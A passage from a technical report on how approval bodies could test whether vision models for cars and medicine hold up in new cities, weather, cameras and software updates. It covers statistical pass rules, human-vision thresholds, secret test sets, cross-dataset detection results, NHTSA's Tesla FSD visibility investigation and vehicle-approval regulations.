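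The body could instead fail a group only if its score is significantly below the threshold. But if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a model exactly at the threshold in every group has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at the 0.25% level and the chance of any false alarm falls below 5%.

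In a safety test, however, the correction can protect the developer but put patients at risk, because a serious weakness could easily go unnoticed. With a threshold of 85%, a model tested on a group of 50 patients would fail at a score of 74% or lower without the correction, but only at 68% or lower with it.

It is safer to make the developer show that every group is above the threshold. The approving body then doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a product with a group below the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and it must pass them all. This also makes it harder for good models to be approved. If the tests are independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each one has only a 12% chance of passing all 20, so the developer needs larger samples.

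If the body approves the product only for the groups that pass, the test needs a correction for the number of groups, since some bad groups would pass by chance. To show with 95% confidence that miss rates are below 1% in all 20 groups, a tester would need 597 trials without a miss in each group, instead of 299. The body should name these groups before the test. If it discovers another weak group afterwards, it should check that group on new data.

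### Thresholds based on human vision

A pass rule also has to set how much fog, blur or noise a model must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much degradation people can tolerate, then requiring the model to keep working up to that point.

The test first needed a common scale for image degradation, because the same increase in brightness can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark one. The scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. Degradation is 1 − VIF, so 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that nothing useful remains. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, also count as 0.

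About 2,000 people viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and reported whether each one showed a car. The team tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, using 1,000 altered images for each kind and showing each image to five people. It then looked for the level of degradation at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy held up to a degradation level of 0.84, and people gave the same answers as on the originals up to 0.91.

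Up to the first limit, the model must be as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Up to the second, its answers must be as consistent as they are when the images are only minimally altered. A tester can run the consistency test on images from a new city without labelling them first.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this sounds worse than it is. On noisy images, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. The rule requires

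loss of accuracy + 1.645 × standard deviation of the estimate ≤ 0

For ResNet50, the loss was 0.45 points and the standard deviation was 0.61, which gives 1.45. At that level of uncertainty, even a perfect score on the noisy images would have failed, because the rule required accuracy to rise by 1 point and it could rise by only 0.47. Allowing a small loss, as a non-inferiority test does, would fix this.

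A follow-up by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared 21 networks with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of change, from no visible degradation to complete loss of the image. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, although the best three beat people under very heavy noise. The study also found that ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that applies each change at five fixed strengths, covered only 33% of the range of degradation for motion blur and 59% for brightness. A model could therefore do well on ImageNet-C and still fail at strengths it leaves out.

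The human limits depend on the experiment. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, so a body would need new measurements for its own cameras and tasks. Drivers can look for longer than 200 milliseconds, which would probably raise the limits. An experiment with fewer participants is less able to detect a decline, so it tends to set a stricter limit for the model.

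A more basic objection is that human tolerance is a poor guide to safety. People see badly in thick fog, but they can slow down. A car that sees only as well as they do and keeps its speed is dangerous. The method also covers only changes to an image's pixels, not unfamiliar road layouts or different patients. It works best as a minimum requirement for image quality, alongside tests at real sites.

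### Secret test data and contamination

Developers can train for a test whose contents they know. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images altered in the same ways as their test images. Its score relative to people on one kind of blur rose from 0.64 to 0.83, where 1 means at least as accurate as people at every level of blur. This training is useful if the camera's images will have similar blur, but the score no longer shows how the network handles changes it was not trained on.

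An assurance body can prevent this by keeping a sequestered test set, which the developer never sees. The developer submits the software, and the body runs it on its own offline computers. The body can publish the kinds of conditions it tests while keeping the images and exact sites secret. It should also return only summary results, because scores for individual images would help the developer work out the labels.

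Repeated attempts leak information even from a secret test set. If ten versions of a model each have a true sensitivity of 88% and are tested on the same 500 patients, the best version would score about 90% on average by luck, assuming their errors are unrelated. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. After a developer fails, its next test should therefore use new data.

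Web-scale pretraining can also cause contamination, since the billions of web images used to train a backbone may include a public test set. Searching for identical files misses cropped or compressed copies. It is better to compare the images' representations and have people check the closest pairs. The developer can supply representations of its training images so that the body can compare them without revealing the test.

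Training and test sets can contain near-duplicates even when no image is copied, because a car may film the same junction on two days or a hospital may scan the same patient twice. Testers should therefore split the data by place or patient, rather than by image. The strongest safeguard is to collect test images after the developer has frozen the model, at sites that supplied no training data.

### Retesting after an update

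Test results apply only to the model version tested. An update that improves night vision may worsen detection in rain, so the developer should not assume that the old results still hold.

Unlabelled images can show how much could have changed. If the body runs both versions on the same encounters,

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of encounters where the versions differ

If the old version missed 0.5% of pedestrians and the two versions differ on 0.1% of encounters, the new one misses at most 0.6%, apart from sampling error. The body can label just the encounters where the versions differ to see which was right. This works only for the conditions in the sample, and if the versions differ often, the new one needs a full retest.

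Frequent updates also give unsafe versions more chances to pass. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. The approving body can demand stronger evidence for each update or limit the number of attempts. Retesting on past failures is a useful extra check for old faults that have returned, but it can't be used to estimate the current miss rate because the developer already knows about those failures.

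### What synthetic images can test

Synthetic images let a tester change one thing at a time. Adding rain to a clear street scene leaves every pedestrian in place, so if the model misses a pedestrian it detected before, the error must come from the added rain. The tester already has the labels, and can create situations that would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running out in front of a car.

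Adding artificial rain to existing images provides little evidence about new places. A hundred rainy versions of one street still show only one street, so they cannot narrow a prediction interval for new cities. Artificial rain may also lack effects that matter in practice, such as reflections on the road or drops on the lens. Such small details can matter, as Miller and colleagues found when they added different kinds of noise to photographs.

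A tester can check the simulation by running several models on images of real and synthetic rain at the same sites. If the models lose similar amounts of accuracy on both, and fail on similar scenes, results on synthetic rain are reasonable evidence of performance in real rain for that camera and those kinds of street. Without this check, a failure on synthetic images is a good reason to test the same condition on real roads, but a pass should not replace any real trials.

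## Driving perception in new places, weather and vehicles

Driving perception modules usually lose accuracy in another country, with another camera or in bad weather, and can lose more than half of it. The danger depends on the type of error. In the best-known comparison of German and American roads, detectors found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them, which is much less serious than missing a pedestrian.

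### What the module receives and returns

*MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical camera-only detector. For each video frame, it receives the image and the camera's position and optical settings, such as focal length. It returns a list of three-dimensional boxes, each with a class, a centre, a size and the direction the object faces. Other modules use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and produces a cloud of points. A program called the planner uses the boxes to choose the car's path and speed, and it cannot brake for an object missing from the list.

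Average precision doesn't weight objects by how much they matter for planning the car's path. Missing a pedestrian in the car's lane lowers the score as much as missing one behind a fence. If a test set has equal numbers of pedestrians and cars, missing the pedestrian in the lane also lowers the score about as much as missing a car parked across the street.

### From Germany to the United States

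Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the same lidar detector separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five. The datasets were KITTI, from the area around Karlsruhe; Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo, from American cities; and nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore. A car counted as found if the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 0.7. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres in the Waymo data, the detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 85.3, compared with 11.9 for the one trained on KITTI.

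Some datasets are easier than others, so comparing two detectors on the same test data is fairer than comparing one detector's scores on its training dataset and on another. For example, the detector trained on nuScenes scored higher on Lyft (89.0) than on nuScenes (73.4), with boxes viewed from above, probably because nuScenes uses a scanner with fewer beams.

Most of the failures came from wrong box sizes. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap to 0.4 on KITTI, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the local one. These detectors had located the cars but gave them boxes close to the sizes seen in training. Suppose a detector predicts a box 4 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, entirely inside a pickup truck that measures 5 by 2 by 1.9. The overlap seen from above is 7.2/10 = 0.72, which is enough for the truck to count as found, but the overlap in three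 dimensions is only 10.8/19 = 0.57, so the truck counts as missed.

The table shows how much different corrections helped, again for unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

| Correction | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Retrain after resizing the cars in the training data | 53.3 | 48.7 |
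| Fine-tune on ten labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Replace each predicted size with the true one | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Detector trained locally | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adjusting the predicted boxes can overcorrect, because the detector already shifts its estimates partway towards the local sizes. Resizing the cars in the training data works better and requires only the average size of local cars, which a developer could get from sales figures.

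Replacing predicted sizes with true ones probably exaggerates how much size matters, since even a detector trained on the target dataset has to estimate sizes. With true sizes, the KITTI detector scored 65.7 on Argoverse, while the detector trained on Argoverse scored 57.8. The study also scored only cars, so it provides no evidence that pedestrian detection transfers as easily.

Differences between lidar scanners also cause problems. *GBlobs* (2025) lists about 160,000 points per scene for Waymo and 25,000 for nuScenes, and finds that such differences bias detectors towards their training data. Datasets also split and name classes differently, so a detector can be marked wrong for a sensible answer, as *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out. An evaluator should therefore match the class definitions before attributing a lower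 score to the new city.

### Pedestrians in other datasets

Pedestrian detectors have transferred badly even between similar places. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) describes two datasets, CityPersons and ECP, with very similar camera mounting, resolution and location. Detectors trained on one still did poorly on the other.

Pedestrian detectors seem to transfer poorly partly because they are too specialised. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that leading pedestrian detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on, but a general-purpose object detector did much better when tested on a different one. Some of the pedestrian detectors' settings, such as the expected shapes of bounding boxes, may have suited the popular benchmarks too closely. Training first on varied, crowded images from the web helped detectors generalise.

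An older review, *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014), found that detectors ranked in roughly the same order across datasets, even when they transferred poorly. This pattern resembles accuracy on the line. The two findings are compatible if the ranking holds until some developers start tuning their designs to one benchmark, because a high score on that benchmark then partly reflects the tuning.

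### New cameras and vehicles

A camera-only detector has to infer distance from the image, so it depends on the camera it was trained with. An object of height H at distance z appears fH/z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. The front camera has a focal length of 1,266 pixels in nuScenes and 2,059 in Waymo. A car 30 metres away in Waymo therefore looks as large as a car 18 metres away in nuScenes. Kotb and colleagues correct for this by having the network predict distance divided by focal length, then multiplying that prediction by the focal length of the camera in use.

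The width of the camera's view also matters. Many detectors start from a fixed set of candidate positions, which they learn in training and then adjust slightly for each image. Kotb and colleagues found that a leading detector of this kind, StreamPETR, kept its predictions within the 70-degree view of the nuScenes camera even when the new camera had a wider view. The camera in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, covers 90 degrees. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 8 metres to the side would be in that camera's view but outside the area where such a detector predicts objects.

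MAGneT-3D instead generates its candidate positions from each new image. After training on nuScenes, it scored 32.9 on nuScenes itself and averaged 18.6 across Waymo, Lyft and ONCE, compared with 12.1 for StreamPETR. The scoring method combines average precision with errors in position, size and direction. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground rather than by overlap, so a box of the wrong size can still count as a detection, unlike in Wang and colleagues' test.

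Moving the same camera to another vehicle can also cause errors. On a flat road, the point where an object touches the ground appears fh/z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, h is the camera's height and z is the object's distance. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) trained a detector on nuScenes, with the camera 1.51 metres above the ground, and tested it on images from a robot's camera at 0.75 metres. A detector that estimated distance only from this point's position in the image would place an object 10 metres from the robot about 20 metres away. The detector scored very low on the robot's images, but the surroundings had changed as well as the camera's height.

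A lower camera makes objects seem farther away than they are, so the car may brake too late. A higher one makes them seem closer. A manufacturer that tests its software in a van should not assume the results hold for a low sports car.

Depth estimators show a similar dependence on the original equipment. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) took three models with quite different designs, all trained on KITTI's recordings from Karlsruhe, and tested them on a new collection of driving scenes. More than 98% of their estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance on KITTI, but fewer than 25% were on the new scenes. The paper suggests that the models had learned KITTI's road geometry and camera settings. The drop may exaggerate the problem. If a new camera made every estimate 30% too long, none would be within that factor, even though the model would still rank all distances correctly. Recalibrating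 the model might then be enough to correct the distances.

### Night, rain and damaged images

For weather, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, trained detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in four other conditions. The table gives average precision over seven classes at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The standard detector, DINO, is unrelated to the DINO backbones. The next three rows use frozen pretrained backbones, and the last adds the team's method, Cauvis, to DINOv2.

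| Detector | Clear day | Foggy day | Rain at dusk | Clear night | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 | 35.2 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 14.1 |
| With EVA-02 | 63.0 | 45.2 | 48.6 | 38.8 | 27.3 |
| With SAM | 69.7 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 28.8 |
| With DINOv2 | 71.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 42.6 |
| DINOv2 and Cauvis | 73.7 | 56.5 | 64.6 | 61.2 | 47.6 |

The detectors with SAM and DINOv2 differ by 1.5 points on clear days but by nearly 14 in rain at night. A carmaker that chose between them on clear-day results could easily pick the one that is much worse on rainy nights.

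Pretraining accounts for most of the improvement over older methods. In rain at dusk, Cauvis scored 31.4 points more than UFR, an earlier method designed for unfamiliar conditions, but a conventional detector with a frozen DINOv2 backbone scored 25.8 points more than UFR. DINOv2 was probably trained on many web photographs taken at night or in rain, so these conditions are new only to the part of the detector trained on driving images.

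The averages hide a worrying difference between classes. In rain at night, the standard detector scored 18.7 for buses and trucks but only 9.0 for pedestrians, riders and bicycles. Cauvis raised these scores to 59.0 and 40.6, but the group that includes the least protected road users was still the hardest to detect.

Li and colleagues also tested detectors on Cityscapes-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial damage to street scenes. At the strongest level, replacing a conventional backbone with DINOv2 raised the average score from 15.4 to 29.3, although the scores on undamaged images were close (42.2 and 44.0). With one kind of noise, the conventional detector scored 0.5. Noise and blur can represent a failing or badly focused camera, but the benchmark doesn't include frozen frames or mud over part of the lens.

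### The bus and truck experiment

Li and colleagues also tested how a colour shortcut affects detection. They built four training sets from cropped images of buses and trucks, with 75%, 80%, 85% or 90% of the trucks being white. The paper's description of the bus colours is unclear, but the experiment makes sense only if white buses became rarer as white trucks became more common. They tested each detector on images with the same colour bias and on the original test images.

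A simplified example shows why the detectors would learn to use colour. Suppose trucks and buses are equally common, and 90% of trucks but 10% of buses are white. A rule that calls every white vehicle a truck and every other vehicle a bus is right 90% of the time. If 75% of trucks and 25% of buses are white, it is right 75% of the time. If trucks and buses are equally likely to be white in the test images, the rule is right half the time, regardless of its accuracy in training.

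As the share of white trucks rose from 75% to 90%, accuracy for trucks on the biased test rose by 4.2%, while average precision for trucks on the original images fell by 21%. It is unclear from the paper whether the 21% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Either way, a developer who tested only on data with the same bias would have chosen the worst detector.

The comparison may understate the effect of the shortcut, because colour and class were strongly linked even in the least biased training set. The original test images are not completely neutral either, since most of their buses and trucks are white. But the experiment changes the shortcut deliberately, which makes it better evidence of cause than a comparison of two cities, where many things differ at once.

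Confusing a bus with a truck would rarely cause a crash by itself, because the planner should avoid both. It could matter at a bus stop, where a planner might allow for passengers stepping into the road. A similar link between background and pedestrians would be more dangerous. Li and colleagues note that pedestrians in Cityscapes mostly appear near the edges of the image, so a detector could learn to favour those positions over the middle of the road.

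### Which scores track driving outcomes

A detection score is more relevant to safety if it reflects how early the module detects an object, as well as whether it does. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If the module first detects a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the car stops in time, but if it first detects them 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 32 km/h. Average precision over all frames might hardly differ between the two cases.

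Planner-based measures address this by running the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the module's output, and comparing the plans. If the planner gives each possible action a probability, a common way to compare them is

difference = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is an action's probability given the true objects and q is its probability given the detected ones. Suppose a pedestrian in the lane gives braking a probability of 0.95, and the planner gives it 0.05 when the module misses the pedestrian. The difference is 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19, or about 2.65. If missing a parked car leaves the plan unchanged, the difference is zero.

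This measure depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner gives too little weight to cyclists, missing one will barely change the plan, and the measure will score a serious error as harmless. Comparing single plans also cannot show whether the car would recover a moment later. Closed-loop testing can, because a simulated car acts on the module's output and its actions affect the next camera images.

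In the car-following simulation discussed earlier, long gaps between detections mattered more than the detection rate, which supports measuring the longest gap in each encounter. But following a car is an easy case for a module with occasional gaps, because the car ahead stays in view. A child who runs out from behind a van may be visible for only a second, so the detection rate could matter more there. A tester should check that a score predicts collisions in each important kind of encounter before relying on it.

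### Tesla in reduced visibility

A US investigation of Tesla concerns another kind of failure, in which a system may not detect that visibility has become too poor for it to work properly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone to steer and brake, and the driver must stay attentive. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it introduced software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

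The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian.

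In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. Based on its own analysis, Tesla said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

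NHTSA has not established that the vehicles have a safety defect. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, calls the failure to detect poor visibility and warn drivers an "alleged defect". In the letter, NHTSA also requests material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", but it has not established that radar would have prevented the crashes.

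The number of crashes also does not give a crash rate. The true number may be higher, because Tesla described data limitations that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's opening summary for the second stage lists six more incidents that may be related. In the letter, NHTSA asks for the monthly distance driven with FSD but not the share driven in fog or glare, so the answer alone would not show how risky FSD is in those conditions.

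Some of NHTSA's other requests are for measures closer to what a planner needs than average precision is. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to warn the driver after visibility falls. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and why in 2024 Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

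NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle. Its investigation would therefore usually not cover rain at night, the hardest condition in Li and colleagues' tests. Their benchmarks do not test for glare from a low sun, which is one of the investigation's main concerns.

The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and is now an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (6 August 2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests in the agency's letter, including those for crash details and test results. The October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists no outcome for the investigation.

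## How vehicle approval bodies could test transfer

American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale, and NHTSA investigated Tesla's software only after crashes on public roads. In the EU and China, an authority must approve each new type of vehicle first. In all three, official tests mostly judge the whole vehicle or its driving system, and most evidence about the perception module stays in the manufacturer's documents. An approval body could instead test the module directly, using recordings kept secret from the developer and made in cities where the developer collected no data.

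### Who approves what

In the US, the finished vehicle must meet federal performance standards. The most relevant, No. 127, covers automatic emergency braking. As National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers.

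On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency as worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars in time. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, and the test results partly support them by showing that the weakness the standard was meant to fix remains. NHTSA had also planned a voluntary review programme for automated vehicles but withdrew it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

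The EU uses type approval, in which a national authority approves a design and the manufacturer may then sell vehicles built to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) set the procedure for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Later guidance (European Commission, 2025) covers the tests the authority itself should run. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency grants type approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

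China's first mandatory standard for automated driving sets a similar level and takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety documents, and third-party tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads. The test scenarios reflect Chinese traffic, so a foreign manufacturer cannot rely entirely on evidence from its home market.

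Euro NCAP, an independent European programme, rates cars for buyers but cannot keep them off the market. It tests the whole car on a track with dummy pedestrians, and its 2026 protocols add variations on the standard scenarios. These variations make it harder to tune a car to the test, but a track still reproduces few of the differences between cities.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

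*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Regulation No. 185, which is for countries with type approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

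The regulation covers systems that drive by themselves, whether or not a person must be ready to take over when asked, but not driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The agreement behind it provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals, so a car tested mostly on one country's roads could go on sale in another. The US does not belong to that agreement, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains how the US could adopt parallel rules through its own procedures, or decline and give reasons.

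Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its assurance case and monitoring after sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described it this way in the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages on coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. The manufacturer must explain the method, measures and targets it used to achieve "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries. Assessors then consider its simulation, track and road tests together. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that miles driven are not evidence. The passages it quotes do not go that far, since they include real-world testing.

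A manufacturer could achieve high coverage without testing transfer. For example, it could divide its domain into a grid by weather, light and road type, then fill every cell with recordings from one city. The grid would be complete but would provide no evidence about performance in a second city. Whether assessors accept such a grid will depend largely on how they interpret "reasonable".

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records two proposals, either of which would help an authority test a car in unfamiliar places. In April 2026, the engineering body SAE proposed letting assessors identify missing scenarios and ask for more evidence. The European Commission proposed that the assessors' own tests could fall inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

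### Hazards without a fault

Conventional safety analysis for cars, under the standard ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a camera with no fault can still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise when the system is not good enough for the conditions or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which engineers look for conditions that trigger a weakness, decide how much risk is acceptable, and turn that limit into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

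ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. Its topics include data, quantitative targets, assurance arguments and re-approval after retraining. Developers must define the input space of a machine-learning module, which covers the outside world (roads, signs, weather) and the data (image size, resolution). If the module meets its requirements in only part of that space, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. Developers can use these rules to build an assurance argument, but an approval authority must still decide whether it is convincing.

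### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to test

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, Britain's national standards body, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a module that detects road signs for an automated vehicle in the UK. Hawkins starts with how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives three requirements from that figure, allowing for speed, braking and the number of video frames the car needs. The module must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and avoid reporting signs that are not there.

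The developers then combine these into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Hawkins asks them to show that boxes bad enough to bring the score below 0.90 also break the 1.2-metre limit. Safety depends on the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres from its true position also brings the score below 0.90. In the Waymo camera described earlier, a sign 75 centimetres tall and 80 metres away is about 19 pixels high. A box one pixel too short still overlaps the true one by about 95%, but a distance calculated from its height would be more than 4 metres too long.

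The score must hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need samples of every viable one. Their dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of less than one image per class for each combination.

The images come from German roads, which makes this an example of transfer. The table shows how the developers deal with the differences.

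| Requirement | How the developers meet it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent the car's own camera | They use a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Its mounting height or focal length may differ |
| All signs are UK signs | They remove images of signs that the UK does not use | Signs found only in the UK are still missing |
| Each sign has equally many images | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop some speed-limit images | The module cannot tell the merged signs apart |
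| Every viable combination of conditions appears | They add synthetic rain, fog and glare | Synthetic weather may differ from real weather |

British traffic also keeps left, so most signs stand on the opposite side of the road from those in the training images. This may be harmless for stop signs, which look almost the same in both countries, but a test on German images cannot reveal whether the module relies on a sign's position. The developers also start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, because they consider the scenes similar enough.

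For verification, people outside the development team assemble a separate set of images. The set includes extremes and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, with synthetic effects where real images are unavailable. The selected model keeps its score above 0.90 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. The aim was for the model to match a competent driver in fog, but the haze level alone does not establish that it does. That would require testing people on the same images, as Hu and colleagues did for frost, blur and noise.

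Hawkins presents this as one round of an illustrative example and notes that the results might lead to a limit on how much fog the car may drive in. An authority should also ask for verification images recorded on British roads with the production car, a requirement the example does not specify.

An assurance case can be complete and still apply only to a narrow range of conditions. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Borg and colleagues released in 2022, has a public assurance case for its machine-learning component that links safety requirements to training data, model choice and test results. But SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately minimal. Someone who wanted to use it on real roads, or just in worse weather, could reuse the structure of the argument but would need new evidence for nearly every part.

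### Components rated as not safety-critical

Carmakers leave some perception components out of ISO 21448 analysis because of their hazard ratings. Under ISO 26262, these ratings depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The lowest rating, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that AI components with this rating still need analysis under ISO 21448.

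One example is a feature that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The hazard is that the perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, and the driver lets go of the wheel. This hazard is rated 2 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 3 for difficulty of control and 2 out of 4 for frequency. Together these give a rating of QM (quality management), which is below the four safety levels. With a frequency of 4, the hazard would be rated B, the second-lowest of those levels. ISO 21448 ignores frequency at this stage, so the hazard needs further assessment either way.

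A hazard rating may not transfer between countries, because how often a driving situation occurs depends on the place. Roads that run alongside motorways may be rare where the developer did the analysis and common in another country, so a rating of QM (quality management) could be wrong for cars sold there.

The argument is sound, but it rests on a constructed example in which Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high. Their sample requirements also show how easily targets can conflict. One sets a minimum of 99% correct decisions about whether the car is inside its domain, and a maximum of one false decision in ten hours. If the module decides five times a second, the 99% target would allow 1,800 false decisions in those ten hours.

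### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below is for an approval body that wants to know whether a car will detect pedestrians in cities where its developer collected no data.

1. The manufacturer freezes the software, declares the operational design domain and lists the cities in its training data.
2. The body divides the domain into a grid by light, weather and road type, chooses which cells to test, and fixes the pass rule.
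3. It draws at least ten cities at random from the domain, leaving out those on the manufacturer's list, and secretly records traffic there.
4. It replays the recordings through the module in its own laboratory. Each pedestrian counts as one trial. The module fails if it detects the pedestrian too late for the car to stop, or loses them for too long.
5. It tests the whole car on a track, with dummy pedestrians, in the weakest cells and in a few others chosen at random.
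6. It approves the car only for conditions with enough evidence, and tests whether the car can tell when it has left them.
7. After an update, it runs both versions on the same recordings and investigates where they differ. It also replaces some recordings each time, so that manufacturers cannot gradually tune their software to them.

The third step is difficult because the recordings must match what the car's own sensors would capture. A shared library for all manufacturers would be cheaper, but with images from another camera, the body would be testing a change of camera as well as a change of city. Software can crop and shrink a sharp, wide image to imitate a narrower camera, but it cannot easily imitate a camera at a different height or another lidar scanner. The manufacturer should therefore supply a production car with recording equipment, and the body's staff should choose the routes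 and drive it.

The sixth step needs its own test because a restriction is only useful if the car can comply with it. A rule against driving in fog would not have helped in the Tesla crashes, where the software gave no timely warning. The body should measure how soon the car detects fog or glare, and whether it then has enough time to slow down or hand over control. If a restriction depends on location, the body should also test the car in places that are easy to confuse, such as a motorway and a road beside it.

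### Cost, secrecy and systems without a separate module

Testing time depends mainly on how rare the failures are. If a recording car meets ten suitable pedestrians an hour, the 299 successes needed to show a miss rate below 1% take about 30 hours per cell. Forty cells would take 1,200 hours, or three weeks for ten cars. The real total would be higher, because testers would have to wait for conditions such as fog at night, and pedestrians filmed on the same evening are not independent samples.

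A rule that allows no misses would also be too strict. A module that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the cells by chance, so the body should plan larger samples and allow a few misses. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% in every cell would take at least ten times as much driving. That may be too expensive for routine approval, in which case replay is better suited to finding weak conditions than to proving that a car is safe.

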